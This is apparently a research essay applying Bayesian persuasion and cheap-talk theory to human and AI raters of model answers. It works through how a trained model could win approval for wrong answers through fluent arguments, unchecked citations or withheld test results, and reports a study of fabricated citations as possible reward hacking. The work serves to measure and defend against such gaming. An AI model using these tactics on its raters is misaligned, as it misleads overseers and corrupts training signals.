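A sender who wants as many approvals as possible recommends all the correct answers, which lets it also recommend wrong answers whose losses to the rater total up to 50. It adds minor errors first, because each causes the smallest loss. All 40 minor errors use 40 units, and the remaining 10 cover one-ninth of the dangerous errors. The wrong-approval rate is 100% for minor errors, 11% for dangerous ones and 82% overall.

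If the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of error, the limit would be 50/130, or 38%, for both. A model that can distinguish them could therefore get more errors approved in total but fewer dangerous ones.

### What the limit assumes

The ceiling on the wrong-approval rate holds only if the rater knows the model's accuracy, knows the reporting policy and applies Bayes' rule correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the rater's posterior that an answer is correct can be too high, and the true wrong-approval rate can exceed the ceiling.

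The second requirement is hard to meet even for a rater with a lot of data. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) shows that when a receiver has to estimate the policy from past cases and the sender uses the textbook optimal policy, the estimated posterior falls below the threshold about half the time, however large the sample grows. This is because the true posterior lies exactly at the threshold, so even a small error can put the estimate below it. A sender facing such a rater has a reason to keep the true posterior somewhat above the threshold by recommending approval for fewer wrong answers.

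The standard calculation also assumes that the rater has no other information. If the rater does have some, the ceiling still holds, but the sender usually can't reach it. In the 2016 article by Bergemann and Morris, a regulator wants a depositor to keep money in a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. The depositor gains 0.9 by staying with a solvent bank and loses 1 by staying with an insolvent one. If the depositor has no other information, the regulator can persuade them to stay 90% of the time when the bank is insolvent. If the depositor has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, the article's formula gives 57%, and if the clue is right 82.5% of the time, it gives 33%. Both figures assume that the regulator sees the clue too. A clue that is right less than about 53% of the time doesn't lower the 90% figure.

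A rater who knows the subject a little is in the same position as the depositor. With odds of one to one and G/L at 0.9, the formula for wrong approvals also gives 90%. A hunch that is right 70% of the time would reduce that to 57%.

The sender may also be unable to reach the ceiling because it can't make enough wrong answers look like correct ones. It doesn't have to know which answers are wrong, though, because the reporting policy only needs to produce the right mixture, just as a doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing whether the patient is ill. Training may not find the best policy, but it can move a model toward it. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning significantly increased the persuasion gains of even small models in its test environments.

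A rational rater who knows the policy never does worse on average with a justification than without one, since the rater could ignore it. If raters do worse on average with justifications, at least one of the calculation's assumptions has failed. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be the reason. Mistaken beliefs about the policy would have the same effect.

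### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% in the first example cuts the limit from 43% to 11%. Under the sender's best policy, the rater still approves every correct answer, because the sender gives the convincing justification with all of them and only attaches it to fewer wrong ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the extreme case, in which a receiver can commit to rejecting whenever any doubt remains. Full disclosure is then an equilibrium if the sender can also commit.

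This depends on the sender being able to adapt and having strong enough evidence. Suppose the policy stays fixed and a matching quotation raises the rater's posterior to 77%, as in the earlier example with a prior of 60%. Raising the threshold from 75% to 80% then stops the rater from approving 16 wrong answers per 100, but also 54 correct ones.

Weak evidence has a similar effect even when the sender adapts. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) includes an approve-or-reject example in which the best available test is equally accurate for good and bad cases. With an approval threshold of one half, the receiver rejects every case, good or bad, unless the test's accuracy is at least 1 − p, where p is the prior probability that a case is good. If that prior is 30%, the test must be at least 70% accurate.

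The next table compares a sender who can prove the truth with one whose best test is 80% accurate. In both cases there are 300 correct and 700 wrong answers, and the sender chooses the policy that wins the most approvals. With the 80% test, that policy can include presenting some failed answers as passes.

| Threshold | Approved when proof is available | Approved when the best test is 80% accurate |
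|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 correct, 300 wrong | 252 correct, 252 wrong |
| 60% | 300 correct, 200 wrong | 242 correct, 162 wrong |
| 70% | 300 correct, 129 wrong | None |
| 80% | 300 correct, 75 wrong | None |

With the 80% test, raising the approval threshold from 50% to 60% is worthwhile because it prevents 90 wrong approvals and loses 10 correct ones. But only 63% of the answers that pass the test are correct, so a rater with any higher threshold approves nothing. A developer who sets the threshold, for instance through how raters are paid, therefore needs to know how strong the model's evidence can be.

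A sender with a more accurate test may prefer to hide it. In *Screening for Choice Sets*, this happens if the receiver always insists on the most accurate test available and approves whatever passes. With a 30% prior that a case is good, the receiver approves 42% of cases when the test is just over 70% accurate and only 30% when it is perfect, so a sender with the perfect test would gain by offering the weaker one. The receiver's best response is a quota with a minimum standard. The receiver promises in advance to approve a fixed share of cases, starting with those that have the strongest evidence, but never approves one that is less than 50% likely to be good. A sender with a better test then has no reason to hide it, because the approval rate stays the same.

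In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a regulator sets the statistical standard for approving products, and their makers decide whether to apply. A stricter standard lets through fewer ineffective products but can discourage makers of effective ones from applying. Similarly, if a model is allowed to decline questions and raters rarely approve answers on a difficult subject, training may teach the model to decline questions it would have answered correctly.

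## Correcting the calculation for raters with mistaken beliefs

A rater can reason perfectly and still approve nearly every wrong answer if the model has changed since the rater got to know it. Suppose a model gets half its questions right and the rater's approval threshold is 80%. An older version wrote fluent arguments for 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 45 correct ones and 10 wrong ones had fluent arguments, so the posterior for a fluent answer was 45/55, or 82%, and the rater approved fluent answers. Further training then raised both rates to 95%.

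| | Older version | After training, rater unaware | After training, rater aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent answers that are correct | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| What the rater believes this share to be | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Wrong-approval rate | 20% | 95% | 0% |
| Rater's gain per 100 answers | 5 | −142.5 | 0 |

In the last row, a correct approval counts as 1 and a wrong one as −4, as the threshold implies. The 25% limit for this prior and threshold applies only if the rater knows the policy.

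The rater might notice that far more answers are fluent than before, but could take this as a sign that the model has improved. If 80% of answers were fluent, the rater would infer from the old rates that 86% were correct. If 95% were fluent, improvement alone couldn't explain it, because under the old rates even a perfect model would write fluently only 90% of the time. A developer can check this without knowing which answers are correct.

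Training on raters' verdicts can exploit an outdated belief that nobody has described, because the verdicts show which justifications win approval. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender in a similar position. The sender sees only what the receiver does, and must learn over many rounds how to persuade a receiver who also has information from other sources.

### When the rater misjudges the model's accuracy

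A rater may understand the justifications but have the wrong prior. The formula for the limit still holds, but p is now the accuracy the rater believes the model has. Suppose the threshold is again 80% and half the answers are right. If the rater believes that 70% are right, the limit rises from 25% to 58%, and if the rater believes that 80% or more are, there is no limit. If the rater believes that only 30% are right, the limit falls to 11%, but the rater will also reject more correct answers when the evidence is weak.

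*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the general theory. The sender and receiver openly disagree about the prior but agree on how likely each piece of evidence is in each state. Either party's posterior can then be calculated from the other's, so disagreement doesn't widen the range of posteriors the sender can produce, but it does change which ones the sender wants.

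In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose value is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects. He initially expects 1.7, while the politician expects only 1.1. If they shared a prior, no test could raise average effort. Because their priors differ, the politician can gain by ordering a test that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5, and otherwise it rises to 1.83. The politician thinks the second result has a 90% chance, so she expects average effort of 1.8. Alonso and Câmara prove that when there are at least three possible values, a sender like the politician can gain for almost any pair of priors.

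The correction matters when raters give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A sender rewarded with the rater's average estimate can't gain if the rater's beliefs are accurate, but it can gain if the rater's prior is mistaken, even by showing only true test results. The politician's gain is real only if her own prior is accurate. Training rewards a model for the scores it actually receives, so the trained model can behave as if it had accurate beliefs about its own record.

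### Persuasion by interpretation

A model can also change a rater's mind by offering an interpretation of evidence that both can already see. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes an investor judging an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate equally likely. Counting all five companies, the investor estimates a 57% chance that the next one succeeds. If a persuader convinces the investor that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, the estimate rises to 80%.

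The investor adopts whichever interpretation makes the known facts more probable. Two failures followed by three successes have a probability of 1.7% if the success rate never changed and 8.3% if it changed after the second company. The investor therefore accepts the persuader's interpretation, even if the success rate never changed. A model can do the same with an agent's log that shows two failed test runs followed by three successful ones, by saying that a faulty test setup caused the failures.

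The need to fit the facts does limit the persuader. An interpretation that makes the facts unsurprising can't also make them strong evidence for something the receiver thought unlikely. For a receiver open to any interpretation, the limit is

highest posterior = prior / probability of the facts under the receiver's own interpretation

or 100% if the formula gives more. Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to an investor who thinks that 20% of funds are good. By his own reading, a year of high returns has a probability of 35% and raises his belief to 43%. A broker can raise it to 0.20/0.35, or 57%, which is enough to make him invest. By the same formula, a rater with a prior of 50% and a threshold of 80% can be talked into approval by any evidence to which the rater's own reading gave a probability of 62.5% or less.

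More evidence doesn't necessarily protect the receiver. Facts with only one plausible reading constrain the persuader, but additional ambiguous facts make the receiver's own interpretation fit less well, so the persuader can more easily offer one that fits better. A receiver in this theory can end up worse off on average than with no persuader, unlike a rational receiver who knows the persuader's policy. The theory assumes that receivers don't come up with new interpretations themselves, and that they overlook that the persuader chose one after seeing the facts. An expert rater may be better at thinking of other interpretations and at taking the persuader's choice into account.

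Barron and Fries tested the theory in *Narrative Persuasion* (2024) with people acting as financial advisers and investors. Both saw ten years of a company's successes and failures and knew that its chief executive had changed once. The adviser sent the investor a story that gave the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor became too optimistic or too pessimistic. Their stories moved investors' beliefs even when investors knew that the adviser had no extra information, and stories that fitted the company's record better moved beliefs further.

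When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the process that actually generated the data, 49% chose the adviser's story. None of three changes intended to protect investors brought the average investor closer to the truth. Competition helped somewhat because advisers made less biased claims when the rival story fitted the data better.

### Whether people update as the theory assumes

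Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested people who knew both the prior and the reporting policy. They asked 400 online workers 20 questions each about which of two urns, X or Y, a computer had picked. Workers saw the probability that it had picked urn X (40% for one group, 20% for the other), the mix of red and blue balls in each urn, and the colour of one ball drawn from the chosen urn. They earned three cents for each correct guess.

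The mixes were set so that a red ball implied posteriors from 20% to 90% in both groups. Rational workers would switch from Y to X at a posterior of 50%, whatever the prior. Instead, the share choosing X rose gradually in an S-shaped curve, and the curve differed between the two groups. Workers therefore did not always choose the likelier urn, and they did not combine the prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule.

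Tang and Ho fitted a model with two corrections. First, it pulls the worker's belief q away from the correct posterior and towards a reference belief that depends on the prior. Second, it makes the choice partly random:

P(choose X) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(2q − 1))

Workers choose the likelier urn more reliably as β increases. On held-out data, this model's squared error was 0.042 in the 40% group and 0.051 in the 20% group. A model that combined rational workers with some who guessed at random had a squared error of 0.123 in both groups.

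In the 40% group, a sender who wanted workers to choose X would have done best with a posterior between 60% and 70%, not 50%. Gradual responses can therefore protect raters from a sender that adapts to them. With β = 3.5 (one of the values that Tang and Ho plot), undistorted beliefs and a prior of 40%, the sender's best policy aims for a posterior of about 70%, and raters approve 80% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. Fully rational raters with a threshold of one half would approve all the correct answers and up to 67% of the wrong ones. The protection is incomplete because raters who respond gradually also approve about 3% of answers that they know to be wrong.

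The urn task is easier than rating in one respect, because the workers could see the reporting policy on the screen. Any errors raters make because of outdated beliefs about the model would add to the kind found in the urn task.

### Language models as Bayesian persuaders

Recent experiments have trained or prompted language models to persuade within the Bayesian framework, but the receivers they measured were also language models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You had senders argue for claims on controversial topics and measured how far the receiver moved on a seven-point scale of support. Reinforcement learning raised a small sender model's average gain over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With a single message, the gain was close to zero before and after training. Training also improved the sender's results with two receivers it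 hadn't trained with, though only slightly for one.

Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the receiver's changes of mind looked reasonable. The claims were also mostly matters of opinion, so the results can't provide a wrong-approval rate.

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He and colleagues had the sender state in its message how likely it was to be honest. A used-car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that he will lie about it. Senders that showed their calculations persuaded the receiver 82% of the time, and those that put the same reasoning into ordinary language 77%, compared with about 60% for other methods. But only the Bayesian senders had been given the receiver's payoffs. When no sender had this information, the Bayesian methods scored 82% and 92%, and the others about 80%.

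A very small sender that showed its calculations succeeded 51% of the time, and fine-tuning it on successful examples raised this to 95%. Much of the persuasive effect seems to have come from the calculations. Removing the payoff and posterior calculations from a stronger sender's messages cut its success rate from 98% to 88%, while removing the statement about honesty cut it only to 95%. Several of the 25 volunteers who compared dialogues found the calculations convincing although they hadn't checked them carefully. This suggests that showing Bayesian reasoning can persuade people who don't follow it, but the volunteers only judged conversations and didn't have to decide whether to accept an offer.

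Language models acting as receivers also have biases. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical London trials and asked for verdicts. The models came fairly close to Bayes' rule but were more likely to convict when the strongest evidence of guilt came first. Senders trained against receivers with varied biases changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than senders trained only against Bayesian receivers. A developer who tests justifications only on a roughly Bayesian AI judge could therefore underestimate their effect on people.

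Scores from one persuasion test may not predict scores from another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, and seven models came first on at least one test. The average rank correlation among the eight tests that gave stable results was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

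Part of the reason is that some models refuse to manipulate. When asked to argue for false claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its texts, but the texts that supported the claim succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score can therefore reflect refusal rather than inability. Such refusals may not protect raters much, because a model justifying its own mistaken answer may not detect that the answer is false.

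### Measuring the raters and recalculating

In practice, a developer can correct the calculation by measuring how its own raters respond to its current model. It needs a sample of answers that have already been reliably marked correct or incorrect, for example by experts with plenty of time. Raters judge these among their ordinary work and say how confident they are in each answer. The lowest confidence at which they usually approve is their stated threshold. The share of answers at that confidence that are correct is their effective threshold, which the formula should use. If raters approve at 80% confidence but only 60% of such answers are correct, the limit for a model that is right half the time is 67%, rather than the 25% given by the stated threshold.

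If approval rises gradually with the share of correct answers, the developer can plot the measured curve and concavify it. But a single curve is misleading if raters trust some kinds of justification more than they should, so the developer should break down the results by kind. In the opening example, the audit would show that raters approve all fluent answers even though only half are correct.

Raters may also give evidence too much or too little weight. Cheng and colleagues use a standard model of this, written here with odds, the probability that an answer is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

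believed odds = (prior odds)^a × (P(e given c) / P(e given w))^b

Bayes' rule has a = b = 1. With a prior of 50% and a threshold of 80%, a rater with b = 2 overreacts to evidence and can be led to approve up to 50% of wrong answers. A rater with b = 0.5 underreacts, and the limit is about 6%. Cheng and colleagues estimated a and b from real verdicts in 446 court sessions. The stronger language models reproduced the verdicts better when their prompts contained these estimates than when the prompts described a judge's persona.

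The audit also measures the wrong-approval rate directly. With 200 wrong answers and a measured rate of 25%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If the measured rate is well above the limit for a rational rater, the raters' beliefs or reasoning must be wrong. Telling them the current rates can correct outdated beliefs, but only until the next round of training, when the developer has to repeat the audit.

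## Separating checkable evidence from assertion

Training can teach a model to attach some kinds of justification to wrong answers more easily than others. A model can write "I have checked this carefully" beside any answer, so the sentence is cheap talk. A test result is hard evidence if the rater can confirm it, because only a program that passes the test can produce a genuine pass.

### What cheap talk can convey

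Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the two parties want similar things. In their model, the sender knows a number that matters to the receiver and, in equilibrium, reports only a range that contains it. The report is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

A standard example shows why detail gets lost. Suppose an answer's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The rater wants to give a score equal to the quality, the sender wants a score 0.1 higher, and each loses the square of the distance between the score given and the score they want. If the rater believed exact claims, a sender with quality 0.5 would claim 0.6. The rater would learn to subtract 0.1, the sender would then claim 0.7, and so on until exact claims carried no information.

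Two vague messages survive. "Below 0.3" earns a score of 0.15, the middle of that range, and "above 0.3" earns 0.65. A sender with quality 0.3 would like a score of 0.4, which is equally far from both. With any lower quality, the sender prefers 0.15, because 0.65 is too high even for its taste. In general, if the sender wants a score b above the truth, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it, so N ranges fit only if

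2N(N − 1)b < 1

There can be up to seven ranges when b = 0.01 but only two when b = 0.1. When b is 0.25 or more, the sender can convey nothing.

A model that earns the same reward for every approval, whether or not its answer is right, always prefers a higher score. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyses senders of this kind, who care only about what the receiver does. In equilibrium, every message such a sender uses must earn the same payoff, because otherwise the sender would switch to a message that earns more.

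This means that justifications make no difference when the rater can only approve or reject. Suppose the prior p is below the approval threshold t. Posteriors average to the prior, so at least one message leaves the rater below the threshold and leads to certain rejection. Every other message must then lead to rejection too, so the rater approves nothing. If p is above t, the same reasoning shows that the rater approves everything, including the wrong answers.

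With commitment, the sender could have won approval for a share p/t of its answers. That was 60% in the earlier example, where the sender gave clean worked solutions for all 30 correct answers and 30 of the 70 wrong ones. Without commitment, the sender would gain by giving clean solutions for the other 40 wrong answers too. An answer with a clean solution would then have only a 30% chance of being correct, and approvals would fall from 60 to none. On the graph used for concavification, commitment lets the sender join two points with a sloping line, whereas cheap talk allows only flat lines.

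The rater can also lose from this. If only 10 wrong answers had clean solutions, the rater would approve 40 answers, 30 of them correct, and both sides would be better off than with no approvals. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows more generally that when the sender cares only about the receiver's action, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only if the sender is certain to get its favourite action.

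Freezing the weights fixes how often wrong answers come with clean solutions, as commitment requires. But training sets that rate beforehand, and it rewards outputs one at a time. If a clean-looking solution wins approval and is just as easy to write for a wrong answer, training pushes the remaining 40 towards clean-looking solutions. Cheap talk is therefore the better guide to what happens to free assertions over repeated rounds of training, at least if raters eventually notice, since those who don't will keep approving.

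Cheap talk works better when the rater has several options. Suppose a model has written two programs, exactly one of which is correct, and the rater will accept a program only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. If the model gets the same reward whichever program is accepted, it has nothing to gain by recommending the wrong one, so the rater can believe it. If the reward is 2 for the second program and 1 for the first, the case matches Lipnowski and Ravid's example of a think tank advising a lawmaker. In the equilibrium that is best for the model, it recommends the second program whenever that program is correct and a third of the time when it isn't, and the rater accepts this recommendation only half the time. Asking a model which of its drafts is best can therefore help even when asking whether a draft is good does not, but only if the reward doesn't favour one kind of draft, such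 as longer ones.

### What makes a statement hard evidence

The formal difference lies in which messages are available. Sobel (2007), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, writes M(t) for the set of messages that the sender can use when the truth is t. In cheap talk, M(t) is the same whatever the truth. If the sender must tell the whole truth, M(t) contains only t. Hard evidence lies between these extremes: some messages are available only when they are true, and the sender may keep them back. (Under certain conditions the receiver treats silence as the worst news, which is the result called unraveling.)

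For AI justifications, M(t) depends on the rater as well as on the statement. A model can put invented words in quotation marks, but a rater who searches the story for them won't find them. The quotation is therefore hard evidence to a rater who can search the text, but cheap talk to a rater who can't or to a reward model that isn't given the source.

In the first worked example, matching quotations came with 54 of 60 correct answers and 16 of 40 wrong ones, and a rater with a 75% threshold earned 6 per 100 answers by relying on them. If the rater can no longer check quotations against the story, all 100 answers can have a convincing one. A rater who realises this approves nothing and earns 0, while one who still trusts quotations approves everything and earns 60 − 120 = −60.

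Even when the rater can access the source, a genuine quotation doesn't prove the answer is right, since 16 wrong answers had genuine quotations. Hard evidence always establishes something specific, and the rater still has to judge how far that supports the conclusion.

| Part of the justification | What it takes to check | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of confidence | A record of how often answers with the same claim were correct | The average accuracy of such answers, not whether this one is right |
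| Reasoning steps | Enough knowledge to follow every step | The conclusion follows if the premises are true |
| Citation | Finding the source, then reading the relevant part | The source exists and supports the claim |
| Quotation | Searching the text and reading around the passage | The words are there and mean what the answer needs |
| Test run | Rerunning the test, or a log that the model can't edit | The program works on those inputs |
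| Formal proof | A proof-checking program, and someone who can read the formal statement | The formal statement is true |

The parts also differ in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to produce. A formal proof may take enormous work to write, but a computer can check it, so the rater only has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the user asked. A model can write a citation in a second, but the rater may need several minutes to find the source and read enough of it. Reasoning steps can be easy or hard to check depending on the reader, because a derivation that a mathematician can check line by line is only an assertion to someone who can't follow it.

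### A study of fabricated citations

Training could favour invented citations if citations win credit and nobody looks them up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this idea. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself, and here the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis before querying any model.

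The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third had well-known sources ("known-real"), a third had real sources that few people cite ("obscure-but-real"), and a third had no correct source ("unanswerable"). Twelve checkpoints, saved versions of a model at different stages of training, answered every question under four prompts. They came from three series of openly available models. Each series began with a base model, trained only to predict text, and continued through three stages of post-training: imitating example answers, learning from comparisons between answers, and a final stage. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated.

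Asking for at least two citations had very different effects before and after post-training:

| | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The difference between the two changes is 47.8 points. It was 33.5 points under the registered analysis, which accepted database matches that often turned out to be false. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the corrected figure was 41.5 points. The fall among base models did not replicate in the only base model among the three, whose fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for citations. Base models also cite very little, so their low rates don't show that they are careful.

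Longer answers have room for more citations, so another prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Of the post-trained models' answers to this prompt, 45.5% contained fabrications, 28.4 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations (12.6 points in the registered analysis). Length alone doesn't explain the effect.

Post-training also raised fabrication overall. On the obscure-but-real questions, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest on these questions, where an honest source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. The prediction failed with both twelve and fifteen checkpoints. The rise was about as steep on the known-real questions, and slightly steeper there with fifteen checkpoints. The fifteen-checkpoint result is more informative because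 that design had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, compared with 73% for the twelve-checkpoint design.

The reward explanation also fits poorly with the timing of the rise, because much of the increase came before the models learned from anyone's preferences between answers. The odds of fabrication were already 10 times those of the base models after the imitation stage, and they reached 17 times after training on comparisons.

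To see what a careless evaluator would reward, Naboulsi built a preference model that used only surface features of citations: how many there were, how well they were formatted, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. It chose the post-trained answer over the base model's answer 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties, so its preferences depended mostly on citation count. This shows what a scorer that counts citations would favour, but not that the reward models used in training score answers this way.

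Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Instruction-following could explain the results equally well, because post-trained models are better at doing what the prompt asks, and a model that can't look anything up can supply two citations on an obscure subject only by inventing some. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training. Raters face the same practical problem either way, because asking for sources that nobody will check mostly produces more cheap talk. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether people approved them, so a wrong-approval rate can't be calculated from it.

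### Whether people open the sources

People rarely check the citations in a chatbot's answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted its answers. Participants could see a source's web address by moving the mouse over its number, and did so for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions, although relevant ones raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five did. People who checked trusted the answers less, but this may be because suspicious people check more.

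In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) came closer to a rater's task by asking 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%, even for the system whose references got the most attention. They were generally satisfied with the systems, including those whose references were less accurate.

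Average rates of checking can hide a split between people who always check and people who never do. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant answered six questions with a chatbot's help. Of these participants, 82 consulted sources other than the chatbot's links on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Participants used the chatbot's own links less, and the most common number opened was zero. If paid raters vary as much, whether a citation counts as hard evidence depends on which rater receives the answer.

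*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary users' preferences among answers from AI systems that search the web. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported the claim, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by researchers with access to the sources. An answer with more citations than its rival was less likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation, while one that drew on more varied sources was more likely to win, by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, answers whose in-text citations did not match their reference list were about 10 points less likely to win. These are correlations, and a reader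 can spot a mismatch without opening any of the sources. Still, they suggest that expert raters need not favour answers with more citations, whereas *Search Arena*'s users did.

Opening the source would often be worthwhile. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, cite a study by Fletcher and Verckist in which 45% of AI answers had at least one significant problem, and sourcing was a major cause. Letting the model search a database doesn't remove the problem. Naboulsi cites Magesh and colleagues, who found that commercial legal research tools with such access still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A real source may also be poor evidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a detector of AI-written text on the pages that four AI search engines cited for 712 questions, and the detector classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated.

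### Turning assertions into evidence

The most reliable way to prevent a model from inventing quotations or test results is to have software supply them. The model can point to a passage and the interface can copy the words from the source, or the developer's own system can run the tests and print the results. This works only for documents the system holds and tests that somebody has written, and the model can still choose a misleading passage.

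When the model has to cite outside sources, it should identify the passage that supports each claim so that the rater doesn't have to search a whole paper. Raters also need time to read the passage and permission to open the source. Paywalls are an obstacle. When Naboulsi had an AI judge with web access re-examine 6,852 citations, it couldn't settle 2.7% of them, and in about a quarter of those cases it noted that a site had blocked access.

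Software can also check that sources exist before the rater sees the answer, but it makes mistakes. Database lookups matched Naboulsi's own labels in only 46% of 50 cases. Adding the AI judge raised this to 96%. In a harder sample of 150, about one in five of the citations the judge called fabricated were real. A developer who penalised every flagged citation would therefore discourage some real ones, probably including citations of sources that are hard to find online.

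A penalty is still necessary if checks are rare. Suppose a citation that nobody checks adds v to the model's reward, a fabricated one costs F if someone catches it, and the chance of that is c. Fabrication stops paying when

cF > (1 − c)v

If c is 10%, roughly the rate at which participants checked in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the penalty F has to be more than nine times v. A penalty that large also makes false alarms more harmful, so someone should confirm a fabrication before the penalty applies.

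The model also needs to be able to answer without citing a source. When Naboulsi stated in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt. Raters lose some genuine leads this way, and rewarding the model for the number of citations would undo the effect.

Claims of confidence need a different method because a single answer contains nothing a rater could look up to check them. On questions with known answers, the developer can have the model state a probability q that it is right, then give it a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.76 by stating 60%, but only 0.60 by stating 100%, so it does best by reporting its confidence honestly. But the method needs reliable answers to a large set of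 questions, and the model may not report its confidence honestly on questions where the only reward is a rater's approval.

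## Requiring disclosure and interpreting what is left out

If the developer's own system prints the test results, a model can't invent them, but it may still be able to leave out the bad ones. A rater who asks why a result is missing can often work out roughly what it was. In 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom showed that this reasoning can force a sender to reveal everything, a result called unraveling.

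### How unraveling works

Suppose a program has a quality grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The model has a genuine report of the grade and can either show it or say nothing. The rater gives a score equal to the grade they expect, and the model's reward rises with the score.

If the rater expected silence whatever the grade, a silent model would score 3, the average. A model whose program has grade 5 would then do better to show its report. The rater can therefore infer that a program without a report has at most grade 4, and the average of the remaining grades is 2.5. Now a model with a grade-4 program does better to show its report too, and the reasoning continues:

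| Grades that might still be silent | Score for silence | Next grade to show its report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

In the end, a program submitted without a report gets a score of 1, and every program above the lowest grade comes with its report. Each step works because the best grade in a group with different grades is always above the group's average.

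The argument requires hard evidence that the model can show without losing points. If showing it loses the model 0.6 points, perhaps because raters mark down long answers, a model with a grade-2 program stays silent, because showing the program would gain it only 0.5 points before the deduction. The average grade among silent models is then 1.5. If the deduction is 1.2 points, models with grade-3 programs also stay silent, and the average is 2.

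The rater must also know what the sender wants. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent submits an insurance claim that leaves out the patient's risk factors. The agent screening the claim notices the omission but wrongly takes it as a sign of more severe complaints, so it assesses the claim too favourably.

The rater must also know that the model has the evidence and must treat its omission as bad news. Both conditions are especially doubtful when people rate AI answers.

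### When the model may have nothing to show

Dye showed in 1985 that silence can remain ambiguous if the sender might have no evidence. Suppose 60% of answers are correct, and the model holds the result of a decisive check with probability q. It shows the result only when it is favourable. A correct answer therefore comes without a result only if the model has none, while a wrong answer always does:

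P(c given silence) = 0.6(1 − q) / [0.6(1 − q) + 0.4]

| Chance q that the model has a result | Silent answers per 100 | Correct ones among them | Posterior after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 46 | 6 | 13% |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

A trusting rater, who draws no conclusion from silence, gives a silent answer a 60% chance of being correct whatever the value of q. With an approval threshold of one half, this rater approves all 100 answers, including the 40 wrong ones. A rater who knows q and reasons correctly rejects silent answers once q is above 1/3. This rater then approves no wrong answers, but also rejects 30 correct ones at q = 0.5 and 6 at q = 0.9.

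Treating missing evidence with suspicion therefore does little harm when the model nearly always has the evidence, but more when it often doesn't. Raters can seldom estimate q, the probability that the model has the evidence, because they don't see which checks it ran in private. A developer that runs the same check on every answer raises q to 1, and if it tells raters this, they know that a missing result was withheld.

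### Whether people are suspicious enough

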